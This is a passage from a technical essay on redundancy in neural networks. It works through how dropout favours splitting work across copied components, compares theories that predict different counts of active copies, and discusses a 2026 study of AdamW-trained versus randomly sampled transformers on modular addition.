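Dropout rewards copies through the training loss itself. Suppose several parts contribute $c_1, c_2, \dots$ to an output, and the contributions add up to the correct value, 1. At each training step, dropout removes each part independently with probability $p$ and divides the surviving contributions by $1-p$ to keep the average at 1. The multiplier of each part is thus 0 with probability $p$ and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise, which has a variance of $p/(1-p)$. The variance of the output is

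$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2,$$

and under squared error this is exactly the added loss.

| Contributions, with $p = 0.1$ | Sum of squares | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.058 |
| ½, ½ | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.25 | 0.028 |

Four equal parts cut the added loss to a quarter. A single strong part cannot match this, because the loss rises if its contribution moves far from 1. Lowering the total slightly below 1 would reduce the variance, but the lowest possible loss would still be 0.100 with one part and 0.027 with four. Each further part helps less, and a fifth equal part saves only about 0.006.

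A backup that takes over fully whenever the first part is missing would do even better than two parts that share the work. If the network needs no rescaling, the output is wrong only when both parts are missing, which happens in 1% of steps. The average loss is then 0.01, compared with 0.056 for two equal shares. But the network must be able to detect that the first part is missing, and building that detector may have drawbacks of its own.

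Ordinary dropout usually removes individual numbers within a layer, so the calculation applies to whole heads only if training drops whole heads. Dropout favours an equal division of the work, but it also makes exact copies less stable, because removing different neurons at different steps gives identical neurons different gradients. Copies that arise this way aren't evidence that gradient descent favours copies among equally good solutions. The Hydra effect also shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout.

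### Predictions at equal loss

These accounts predict different numbers of active copies in a network when we hold its function and loss fixed and change one other condition.

| Account | Wider network | More training examples | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-circuit prior | No more copies | No more copies | No more copies |
| Bayesian sampling | More surplus, silent or copied depending on the number of weights | Stronger preference for a low $\lambda$ | Weaker preference for a low $\lambda$ |
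| Collapse through gradient noise | More identical or silent neurons | No direct effect | More identical or silent neurons |
| Stepwise learning | More sharing in linear layers, less predictable for attention heads | No direct effect | Little change |
| Dropout | More parts with smaller shares | No direct effect | No direct effect |

Varying the amount of data is a good way to test the Bayesian account. By the earlier count, a spare neuron with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight adds ½ to $\lambda$ if it is silent and 2½ if it is a copy. The probability of a silent neuron relative to a copy then grows as $n^2$, so ten times as many examples should multiply it by a hundred.

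The Bayesian account and collapse predict opposite effects of raising the learning rate. If SGD were a Bayesian sampler, doubling the learning rate would double the temperature, which has the same effect as halving the number of examples and should weaken the preference for few distinct neurons. Under collapse, a higher learning rate should reduce the number of distinct neurons, which is what Chen and colleagues usually observed. Weight decay is less useful for distinguishing the accounts because its effect on separate copies depends mainly on depth, as it did for the parallel chains.

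No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary all these conditions at equal loss and count the active copies. Sager and colleagues changed only the learning rule, and Wang changed only the initial balance of the weights. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison with random sampling, using one-layer transformers on addition modulo 67. They trained one network with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and found the other with a long random walk designed to reach typical solutions at a given loss. Both networks had the same total weight size and answered every test pair correctly, although their training losses were about 0.14 and 0.37.

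They compared the networks by effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses substantially. The maximum for the matrices below is 128. The last column gives my estimate for a matrix of the same shape filled with independent random numbers.

| Weight matrix | AdamW | Random walk | Pure random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 2.2 | 96.8 | about 103 |
| Attention keys | 7.2 | 97.4 | about 103 |
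| MLP input | 48.1 | 116.1 | about 124 |
| MLP output | 33.7 | 116.6 | about 124 |

Training with AdamW produced a much more concentrated network than random sampling did. But the sampled network's values are close to those of random numbers, so weights that do nothing may account for much of its extra rank. A high effective rank is therefore weak evidence for active copies.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues also trained both networks further on the original examples plus 500 new ones with random labels. Accuracy on the original test pairs fell to about 75% in the AdamW network and about 95% in the sampled one. They attribute the difference to richer features in the sampled network, which act as a buffer. Inert weights could have the same effect if the network can use them to memorise the new examples without disturbing the old computation. Removing the weaker directions from the sampled network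 before the extra training could distinguish these explanations. If those directions contain active copies, removing them should shrink the right answer's lead or cause other parts to take over, whereas removing inert weights should change nothing.
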